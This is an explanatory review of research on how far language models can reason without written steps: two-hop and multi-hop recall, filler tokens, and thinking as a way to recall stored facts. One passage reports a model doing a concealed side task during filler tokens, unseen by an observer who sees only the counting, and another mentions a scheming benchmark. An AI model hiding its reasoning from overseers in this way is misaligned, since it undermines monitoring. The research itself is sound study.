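| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | almost 0% | 97% |
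| Isolated | Isolated | almost 0% | 84% |

The standard model first memorised its training questions. Much later it began to answer new combinations of practised facts, and later still, combinations that started with an isolated fact. It never learned to use an isolated fact as the second step, even after 3.5 million training steps, although it could answer correctly when asked about that fact alone.

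To find out why, Zhang and colleagues read off the model's best guess at each layer. By layer 5 the model had identified the bridge, and from layer 6 onward the final answer became more probable. So the first five layers do the first hop and the last three do the second.

They then tested whether the model represents the bridge the same way regardless of how it gets there. They took a two-hop question whose bridge was B and an unrelated single-fact question whose answer was B, and pasted the layer-5 activations for B from the single-fact question into the two-hop one. If the model still gave the right final answer, the two representations of B were interchangeable. Early in training these swaps usually failed. Swaps from practised facts began to work around when the model learned to combine practised facts, and swaps from isolated facts began to work later, as the model learned to start from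 those. Pasting in random noise lowered accuracy, which confirms that the model relies on these activations.

The first hop therefore works for both kinds of fact, and the problem must lie in the top layers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers have already found the answer, and the top layers only have to convert it into an output. A linear map fitted from the activations at layer 5 to those at the last layer, with a single matrix for all the questions, also supports this. It was almost perfect for single facts and clearly worse for two-hop questions, where the top layers still have a lookup to do. Blocking the top three layers' attention to the entity in the question made little difference on single facts, but blocking their attention to the bridge reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero.

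The model has learned an isolated fact only in its lower layers, where it is available at the start of a question. By the time the model has found the entity that links one fact to the next, the computation has moved past those layers.

Zhang and colleagues repaired this in two ways. In one version, they trained the top three layers directly on the isolated facts, using layer-5 activations as input instead of tokens. This substantially improved scores on both of the failing test sets without any new two-hop examples. In the other, they made the top four layers use the same parameters as the bottom four, so the network runs one block of layers twice and whatever the lower half learns is also available in the upper half. An appendix gives lower scores for this second model than the table does, about 80% for isolated-then-practised questions and 60% for pairs of isolated facts, so the size of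 the improvement is uncertain. Sharing layers also worked on natural-language questions built from Wikidata facts, where a GPT-style model with shared layers scored 79% when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both were.

Sharing layers adds no serial depth. Both models compute eight layers per pass, and the repaired one has only half as many distinct layers. The standard model had enough steps for two hops, but it had stored the fact where the second step couldn't use it. So K(b) at one forward pass can contain A→B and B→C but not A→C, even though a network that stored its facts differently could derive A→C with the same amount of computation.

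### The cost in training data

Models need many more training examples to learn longer chains of facts. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest GPT-2 model from scratch on facts about 500 invented people with 20 relations, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". They also trained it on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" and then tested it on questions it hadn't seen, which it had to answer without writing any steps.

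The model reached close to 100% accuracy on two-hop questions with 20,000 training questions. It needed 200,000 to do the same on three hops and 2 million on four. With half as many, it scored only 4.9% on three hops and 6.3% on four. Each extra hop multiplies the number of possible questions by 20, so the number needed for training grew tenfold per hop even though the share needed fell from a half to a quarter to an eighth.

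This multiplication seems to be the main cause. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 questions were enough to teach a model to answer four-hop questions. Training order also mattered, as a model that learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop questions needed only 100,000 four-hop questions.

The successful four-hop model worked through the chain layer by layer. Changing the activations for the first person in the chain had the greatest effect in the first layer, changing those for the second person mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and so on. Yao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops if the pattern of attention doesn't depend on the person in the question. Like the earlier bound, this one is very loose. For a network of GPT-2's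 width using 16-bit numbers, it requires a second layer only when the chain is more than a million hops long.

The test questions here combined facts in new ways, but the training set was large enough that nearly every fact would have appeared in other questions. The test questions therefore resemble the practised-then-practised questions of Zhang and colleagues, so the data requirement applies to the most favourable case.

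### Two hops in seven sentences

Ordinary text contains nothing close to 2 million tidy practice questions. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained transformers and several alternative designs on a trillion tokens, mostly web text, then gave them what may be the simplest two-hop test. Three sentences state the birth years of three people. Three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the last sentence asks when one of these other people was born. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

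Nearly all the models stayed within 5 points of guessing. Only the largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, did better. They scored about 50%, the same as a model that solved a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest. Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text in with the sentences. The transformers scored at least 99.5% when the question asked for a birth year that the text stated directly, even with the unrelated text added, so finding a single fact was not the difficulty.

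The explanation from the invented world doesn't apply here, because both facts are in the prompt and the model doesn't have to retrieve them from any particular layer. Thirty-two layers should also be plenty for two lookups. The more likely cause is that training on web text rarely pushes a model to learn to follow such a link in one pass. Allen-Zhu recommends mixing multi-hop examples into the training data early, because such skills can be hard to teach after a model's main training. The experiments tested models that had not yet been trained for conversation or reasoning, so they don't show what the models could have learned from that training.

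### Frontier models do better

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested commercial models on chains of real-world facts about elements, US states, prizewinners and ages at death. The models had to answer immediately. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions correctly. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler tokens raised these scores to 60% and 34%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 17% and 5% without filler, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9% in its best setting. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

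Google offers no way to turn off this Gemini model's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the opening of the answer for it and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. Hidden reasoning could still have raised the scores, but Greenblatt puts the chance of a large overestimate at a bit less than 10%, partly because the model failed on four-hop questions, which it should have been able to answer with hidden reasoning.

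Missing facts can't explain the errors. Claude Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the single facts and answered 96.8% of the chains correctly when it could reason first, but it did worse than Opus 4 when it had to answer directly. A related experiment suggests that the serial step causes the difficulty. Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% when adding two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, but 7.3% when naming the element whose atomic number was the sum of two such numbers. Gemini 3 Pro, with filler, scored 89.0% and 36.0% on the same tasks. A network can recall the two numbers in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum.

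### Why the results differ

Some of the frontier models' successes could come from shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen the actor's name near "United States" may answer correctly without working out that the year was 1984. They therefore leave out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Greenblatt instead chained unrelated facts and made sure that always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%. Some shortcuts could remain, but GPT-4 would have had many of the same ones and still got over 90% of the two-hop questions wrong.

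Training data probably explains more. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes an experiment in which Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o learned invented facts through additional training. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one. This is roughly what the layer explanation of Zhang and colleagues would predict. Well-known facts appear in many settings in training text, sometimes as the second step of an inference, so a model has had the chance to learn them in its upper layers too. It has had no such chance with newly taught facts. If this is right, a natural fact should help most when it comes second.

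In the closest frontier counterpart to Allen-Zhu's test, Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt. Opus 4.5 then answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions, provided that the prompt repeated the problem and the tables. So models can learn to follow links in a prompt without writing anything down. But Opus 4.5 differs from Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models in size, data and later training, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them made the difference.

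Large models may also use a different method from small ones. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the common assumption that large models work through the hops in layer order. Researchers could separate the effects of data and scale by repeating the experiment with practised and isolated facts on a current frontier model. They would teach it a few thousand invented facts and use only some of them in two-hop questions. If the model still couldn't use the isolated facts as second steps, larger models would have the same storage problem as the 8-layer one, and their success on natural facts would come from practice.

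## Extra tokens that carry no content

In Greenblatt's two-hop tests, Gemini 3 Pro did better when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question, although those numbers contain no information about elements or prizewinners. Such filler can help because a transformer does a full set of calculations at every position in the text, whatever token is there, so the model can use the extra positions to work on the question.

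### More positions, same depth

In each layer, every position reads the previous layer's output at that position and earlier ones. If 300 filler tokens follow a question, each goes through all the layers, and the position that produces the answer can read from all of them. The model processes the filler tokens in parallel. A filler position can use in layer 10 what an earlier one computed in layer 9, but every path from the question to the answer passes through each layer only once, so filler adds no serial depth.

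Written reasoning adds depth to a model's computation because each written token goes back in at the first layer. In a 32-layer model, twenty passes allow 640 layers of work in sequence. Filler tokens are the same whatever the model has worked out, so they can't carry a result back to the first layer.

Filler tokens should therefore help more with trial division than with the shuffled cups. Each filler position could test one prime, and the answer position could check whether any of the tests had found a factor.

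Each position can only use information from earlier ones, so filler can help the model work on a question only if it comes after the question. Repeating the question also adds positions, and it lets the model use the whole question when processing each word of the second copy, including the opening words, which it first processed before seeing the rest.

### Teaching a small model to use dots

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) cite two studies from 2023 in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than when they answered directly. They then show that a small transformer can learn to use filler tokens.

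In 3SUM, the main task in "Let's Think Dot by Dot", the model receives a list of digit strings and must decide whether any three of them have column sums that all end in 0. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three strings qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0. The model can divide this work among the dots. At each dot, it adds one pair of strings in one layer and searches for a third that completes the triple in the next. At the answer position, it checks whether any of these searches succeeded. A list of 12 strings has 66 pairs, and the model can check them in parallel because no check depends on another.

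A 4-layer model with dots solved lists of 12 with 100% accuracy. Models without dots scored 66%, close to guessing, although they trained for five times as many steps.

The model needed help to learn this, so half of its training examples had the sums of the pairs written out in place of the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained models on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, the same as without filler. They also tried chains of thought in which later steps depended on earlier results, as human reasoning usually does. In eight of nine runs, the models learned nothing they could apply to dots. This gave reason to doubt that language models would learn to use filler from ordinary text. Pfau and colleagues point out that even if they did, any polynomial number of filler tokens would leave them within TC⁰.

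### Large models that use filler without special training

Some commercial models can use extra tokens anyway. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on 907 mostly easy competition problems, about two thirds of them from a middle-school contest, and on generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations. The prompt contained ten solved examples and an instruction to reply with only a number. Greenblatt then either added a line after the problem that counted up from 1 or repeated the problem several times.

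Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the competition problems when it answered without reasoning first, and 51% when it was also given either 300 filler numbers or five copies of the problem. On arithmetic, ten copies of the problem raised its score from 46% to 60%. With 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved 90.6% of the competition problems, so the improvement from filler was about an eighth of the improvement from reasoning.

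The table shows arithmetic scores for several models. The scores come from a separate run, so the figures for Opus 4.5 differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Direct answer | Counting to 100 | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
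| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 14.2% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |

The last three models showed no clear improvement with either method, while GPT-5.2 improved only with repeats. Filler greatly lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score but raised its score on the competition problems from 46% to 53%.

Telling a model that it has extra space to process the problem might improve its score even without the filler. Greenblatt tested this by telling Opus 4.5 to expect filler and then leaving it out. The model scored 45.8% on the competition problems, almost the same as when the prompt didn't mention filler. It scored 51.1% when the prompt included the filler numbers but called them distractors.

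It is less clear why parallel work helps with arithmetic, which looks serial. One of Greenblatt's problems is (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means division rounded down. Five of its six operations have to happen in order, so extra positions can barely reduce the number of sequential steps. They could still help within an operation, since multiplying two-digit numbers involves several smaller products that the model can compute in parallel. Greenblatt notes that better arithmetic might account for all the gains, including those on word problems.

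### What happens at the dots

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked inside two large models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to see what they do at the filler positions, which scores alone don't show. They chose tasks with a clear intermediate result, such as adding two facts (for example, the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon) or solving a short series of equations in which each variable depends on the one before. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on the equations from 31% to 61%, but its score on sums of two facts rose by only 3 points. The same model had shown no clear gain on Greenblatt's arithmetic.

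Brauer and colleagues read the intermediate results with the logit lens, which converts the activations at any layer and position into the tokens the model would predict from them. For sums of two facts, the first number appeared at the earliest dots and the second at later ones. The total appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, usually both numbers still appeared but the total did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

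Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover these results without knowing what to look for. For each question, they collected the 50 tokens that stood out most across the filler positions and gave the list, but not the question, to another language model. On questions that the original model had answered correctly, this second model named the correct intermediate results 82% to 94% of the time, depending on the task and model.

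The judge did some of this work itself. When the researchers replaced the two numbers in DeepSeek V3's lists with random ones, the judge's success rate on sums of two facts fell from 82% to 39%. It presumably still succeeded in those cases by recognising element names in the lists and supplying the atomic numbers. The equations contained no such clues, and their correct value was among the top two numbers 82% of the time without any judge.

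A readable number could be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored activations at 100 dots from the first question into the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, and in 13% of pairs the model gave that answer outright. For sums of two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was easiest to read had 93% of the effect of copying all the filler. Copying the other 41 positions had little effect. The model's answer therefore depends on what it has computed at particular dots.

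The researchers also compared filler with written reasoning on the equations. With filler, as in a direct answer, early values appeared in lower layers and later values in higher layers, but the values were spread over more positions. In written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. These results are consistent with filler adding width and written tokens adding depth, though the comparison covers only one task and one model.

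### Gains that have another cause

The usual explanation for gains from filler is that the model does extra work on the question, but this doesn't explain every gain. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models, some of them with 17 kinds of filler. The results for Opus 4.5 fit the usual explanation. Repeating the word "pause" after a four-digit multiplication problem raised its accuracy by 8.9 points, while repeating it before the problem raised accuracy by only 1.6.

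Qwen3-235B behaved differently. When the prompt contained no solved examples, adding counting as filler after the problem raised the model's multiplication score from 57.3% to 60.9%. Baherwani and colleagues then blocked the filler positions from reading anything that came before them, so no work on the problem could have happened there, and the score was still 60.7%. The filler may have changed how the model distributes its attention, or the filler's position in the text may have mattered.

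The kind of filler can also matter a lot. Lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from 90.6% to about zero, because the model wrote long responses instead of short answers. Gemini 3 Pro's sharp drop on arithmetic might have a similar cause, but Greenblatt's scores aren't enough to tell.

The largest gain in the study, from 62% to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is probably inflated. The researchers couldn't force this model to answer at once, so they discarded the responses in which it reasoned openly. Models reason openly more often on hard problems, so the remaining problems would have been easier.

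Opus 4.5 could also use filler for a second task. Baherwani and colleagues told it to multiply two numbers but to reply "N/A" if the product was odd. It followed the rule on 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with filler, and its multiplication was as accurate as before. An observer who saw only the counting would have seen no sign of the extra work.

### One forward pass is not a fixed budget

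Filler still helps some of the newest models. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly solved 77.1% of 897 competition problems, which apparently came from Greenblatt's set. With no reasoning tokens, counting to 10 raised its score by 2.1 points, counting to 100 by 9.5 and counting to 500 by 12.4. On a numerical test of strategic scheming, however, counting to 10 lowered its score by about 14 points. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) describes Astra as a looped model, so these results are not clean evidence about ordinary transformers.

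Even in an ordinary transformer, the amount of computation behind a direct answer grows with the length of the prompt. At roughly two operations per parameter per token, a model with 7 billion parameters spends about 0.7 trillion operations on a 50-token question. Adding 300 filler tokens raises this to 4.9 trillion, seven times as much. The model still writes nothing before its answer, and the serial depth is the same.

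A budget of "one forward pass" therefore fixes the depth of the computation but not its width. To define K(b) at that budget, an experimenter also has to specify how many tokens come after the question, including any instructions about how to answer. The wording of the question matters too, because if the crucial detail comes at the end, the model can't use the earlier positions to work on it.

A larger allowance doesn't always add to K(b). Opus 4.5 scored 58.7% on arithmetic after counting to 100 but 55.5% after counting to 1,000. Testers should try several lengths of filler, and some repeats, before concluding that a model can't answer a question without written reasoning.

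## Thinking as a way to recall stored facts

Thinking helps language models answer even questions that require no deduction, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig. The reason is less obvious than in arithmetic, where a model can use the extra computation to find intermediate results. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B answer trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset from memory. It scored 45.2% when they forced it to skip its reasoning and 60.1% when it reasoned first.

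Thinking may have helped the model recall facts that it had stored but couldn't reach in a direct answer. It may also have helped the model make good guesses about facts it had never stored. To tell these apart, researchers need evidence, other than the model's answer to the question, of what it has stored.

### Encoding and knowing

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for such evidence in Wikipedia, which most models were probably trained on. They collected 2,150 facts, each linking two things in the order the article mentions them. A direct question asks for the second thing, as in "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" A reverse question asks for the first, as in "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

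Two tests check whether the model has stored the fact. In one, the model receives the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and has to continue it. In the other, a direct question replaces the unfinished last sentence. Four more questions ask about the fact without the passage, in both directions and in two phrasings each. The model answers every question eight times. If g(q) is the share of correct answers among those that a grader could mark right or wrong, then the model

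- encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two tests with the passage;
- knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without it.

Calderon and colleagues never allow thinking in the encoding tests, because a model that reasons could complete the passage by combining other facts or making an educated guess, and the test would not measure storage. They test knowing both with and without thinking, and sort the facts into five profiles based on the results. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of their 13 models.

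| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 43.5 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 20.3 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 19.0 | 31.6 |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
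| Encoding failure | Not encoded, not known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 23.1 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts despite having encoded them (26% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5). Thinking recovered 58% of these unrecalled facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 64% for GPT-5. Across all the models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40–65%.

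Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall them better. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion one, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But the larger model also had far more stored facts to fail to recall. Direct recall rose from about 6% to 47% of encoded facts, so size seems to have helped with both storage and recall.

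Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, since a model needs to pass only one test out of two to encode a fact but four out of four to know it. A model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%. Real results aren't independent, but a gap remains in a fairer comparison using direct questions, which have the same answers as the encoding tests. GPT-5 passed both phrasings of the direct question for only 82.9% of the facts it encoded.

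The passage may also make the answer easier to guess. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro discard facts with guessable answers, but 100 words about a subject still narrow down the possibilities more than the question alone does. In terms of K(b), an encoded fact is one that the model can give in a direct answer when the prompt gives it an unusual amount of help.

### Facts that are hard to reach

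Models have particular trouble recalling facts about obscure subjects. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded, against 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking raised recall by 20 percentage points for the obscure facts and 11 for the popular ones.

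Reverse questions are also hard. For facts it had encoded, GPT-5 answered 74% of them without thinking, compared with 82.9% of direct questions. Thinking reduced this gap from 9 points to 2, so it helps most where recall without thinking is weakest.

Both patterns suggest that a stored fact stays tied to the form in which the model learned it. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that models store the same fact separately for different kinds of task, whether they learned it in their main training or later. If so, a model can fail to answer a question because the question leads to a part of the network where the fact isn't stored. Similarly, the 8-layer model in the two-hop experiments had stored isolated facts where its second step couldn't use them.

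The failure often occurs at the first token of the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them complete the rest. For answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy. The correct token gives away part of the answer, so a success doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. But the models could also correct most of the errors that the token fixed by reasoning instead. Thinking lets a model write other text before it has to produce the first token of its answer.

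### Thinking with the content removed

The text a model writes while thinking could help by giving it more computation or by putting useful information in its context. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects using three models that can run with reasoning on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same parameters, and so the same stored facts, in both modes. The researchers took 1,000 questions each from SimpleQA-Verified, which contains difficult questions on many subjects, and EntityQuestions, which contains questions made from simple templates, and sampled up to 100 answers per question.

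Reasoning raised pass@k in all three models on both sets, and the advantage often grew with k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k. Without reasoning, the models didn't catch up even with 100 tries, which suggests that thinking does more than make likely answers more likely. Breaking questions into steps doesn't seem to explain the gain, since about 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact. The questions that need more than one fact didn't benefit more from reasoning, although there were too few of them to rule out a difference.

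A model can score higher on pass@k without recalling more, because more varied guesses are more likely to include a right answer in 100 tries, especially when few answers are plausible. Calderon and colleagues checked for this by counting the questions that a model got right almost every time, a number that more varied guessing can't increase. Thinking increased this number in most models trained to think. Gemma 3 reasons step by step only when the prompt asks for it. When prompted to do so, its larger models got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently, so the reasoning may mostly have produced a wider range of guesses.

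Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of computation alone by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single try rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% with the repeated sentence on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. The model might do better in reasoning mode simply because it trained more in that mode, so the researchers also tried the sentence just once. Accuracy was lower than with the repeated sentence, which shows that the length matters. They call this benefit from extra tokens a computational buffer.

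In another of their experiments, ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If the figures are comparable, the repeated sentence produced about three quarters of the gain from reasoning on a single try on SimpleQA-Verified, and more than four fifths on EntityQuestions. It did less well over many tries, never fully matching real reasoning at any length.

On SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k improved as the repeated dummy text grew to 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

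Gekhman and colleagues describe extra reasoning tokens as a way past the depth limit of a single forward pass. The repeated sentence can't work this way because it adds parallel work but no serial depth, like filler in mathematics. Parallel work may suit recall, since a model could follow several associations with the question at once.

In one of the paper's examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning on, although its chain of thought contained little more than the question and a plan to run a web search, which it couldn't do. Repeating "Let me think." also led to 2018, but a single "Let me think." led to a wrong answer. This is modest evidence of recall, because the first answer was only a year off and a small shift between two plausible years would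 look the same.

### Related facts as cues

Besides a search plan, chains of thought often contain possible answers and facts about the subject, even when no fact follows from another. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that these facts help the model recall the answer, an effect they call factual priming. They extracted the facts from Gemini 2.5 Flash's chains, removed any that repeated the question or revealed the answer, and gave the model the remaining list.

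The lists improved recall much more than meaningless text of similar length, whether reasoning was on or off. On EntityQuestions with reasoning on, a short list of facts worked as well as the full chain of thought and took much less computation.

For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model incorrectly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then gave it only the first nine kings, with reasoning off, and it still named Birendra. When they replaced the list with meaningless text, it named the seventh king. Similarly, most people know the alphabet in order but have to recite it to find the seventeenth letter.

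The experiment may overstate the effect of related facts, because the filter removed only statements that tied the answer to the question. A list could still mention the answer in another context, and some of the improvement may come from its mere presence there.

Priming would also explain why models do so well on the encoding tests, where the Wikipedia passage supplies the context in which the model learned the fact. A model that thinks has to write that context itself.

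Some of the facts a model writes while thinking may be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 chains of thought per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the chains with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one invented fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions probably produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared chains written for the same question. They plotted the success rate of chains with invented facts against that of clean chains. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. A line with slope 1 through the origin would mean no difference. They take this as a sign that invented facts lead to wrong answers, but the evidence is weak. Some of the success rates are based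 on as few as 10 chains, and random error in the rates for clean chains lowers the slope even if invented facts do no harm.

The researchers estimate that discarding chains with invented facts would still raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Their method needs a web search to check the facts, so the improvement doesn't count toward what the model can recall by itself.

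### Training a model to recall

Companies usually train reasoning models on mathematics and programming, which may not teach them the best way to recall stored facts. Ma and Hewitt found some evidence of this. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt slightly raised the TriviaQA scores of all four reasoning models they tested, but lowered the mathematics scores of three of them.

They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA by reinforcement learning, a method in which the model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended on the final answer and its format, not on the reasoning. The model's score on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Training the model to imitate its own successful chains of thought raised the score only to 63.8%.

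The score improved less on other sets of questions, by 4.2 points on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, and by 2.1 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts. On SimpleQA, it rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be due to chance. The model may have learned partly what sort of answers TriviaQA uses. It may also have stored few of the facts in SimpleQA, in which case better recall couldn't help much.

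The chains of thought grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in the content of the reasoning. Often the trained model reached the right answer sooner. They write that it sometimes seems to "just guess more accurately" after brief reasoning. They also point out that reasoning used for recall needn't make sense to a reader, because it only has to bring up the stored fact.

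Reinforcement learning can also improve direct answers. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), it can make a model reliably recall facts that it used to produce only rarely, without teaching it new ones. The model has to produce the correct answer occasionally, or there is nothing to reward. As with distilled reasoning, such facts can then enter K(b) at a smaller budget.

### Recall or an informed guess

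A model could work out where Oasis first played without having stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues imagine a chain of thought that goes from Oasis to Manchester, where the band formed, and then to the Boardwalk, a well-known Manchester club that put on new bands in the 1990s. The model might reach this conclusion every time, so consistently correct answers could still be informed guesses.

The profile called inference without encoding helps test whether thinking recalls facts or produces informed guesses. If thinking mostly produced informed guesses, it should help with unencoded facts about as often as with encoded ones. Only 0.3% of facts had this profile for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.8% for GPT-5. These low percentages are weaker evidence for recall than they seem, because the models had encoded nearly all the facts and had few left to guess.

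GPT-5-mini is a better case because it failed to encode about 17% of the facts (some 360). Thinking let it answer about 19% of these, compared with 52% of the facts it had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Across the models trained to think, the success rate was 5–20% for unencoded facts and 40–65% for encoded ones.

Thinking therefore helps much more when the model has stored the fact, and recall is probably the main reason that it helps. If guesses succeeded equally often for stored and unstored facts, guessing would account for a little over a third of the facts that GPT-5-mini recovered by thinking. The share could be higher, because a model that hasn't stored a fact may also know less about the subject to base a guess on. It could also be lower, because the encoding tests may have missed some stored facts. Calderon and colleagues prefer recall as the simpler explanation, since their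 questions don't require combining facts.

Researchers could get a clearer answer by training a model on detailed biographies of invented people and leaving one fact out of some of them. The model would then have as much related information about the missing facts as about the stored ones, and it could only get the missing ones right by guessing.

### Longer thinking and wrong answers

Turning reasoning on helps a model recall facts, but making the reasoning longer often doesn't help further. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 reasoning models three sets of factual questions and varied how long they thought. Most showed no consistent rise in accuracy with longer thinking. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its scores barely changed.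 These findings are compatible with those of Gekhman and colleagues, because they compared reasoning with no reasoning, and their dummy text stopped helping after about 2,000 tokens.

Longer thinking changed how willing the models were to answer. On SimpleQA, the share of questions gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points from low to high effort, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors at higher effort, but in 93% of the cases where an error disappeared, it declined to answer rather than answering correctly.

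Zhao and colleagues describe a chain of thought in which gpt-oss-20b tries to recall when a researcher received an honour. The model starts with "maybe in 2005", adds invented supporting details, and ends up fairly confident in 2005, which is wrong. At low effort, it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. This looks like factual priming with false facts, since the model generates each new detail from text that includes the ones it has already invented.

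They also argue that thinking can help only up to a limit. For an arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday, the question doesn't reveal the answer, so more thinking can't add information that the model's parameters lack. This is right, but the limit may be far above what the model can recall directly. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the Wikipedia facts and directly recalled 72%. For more obscure facts the limit is presumably lower, and a model that keeps thinking after reaching it can only become more confident in a guess.

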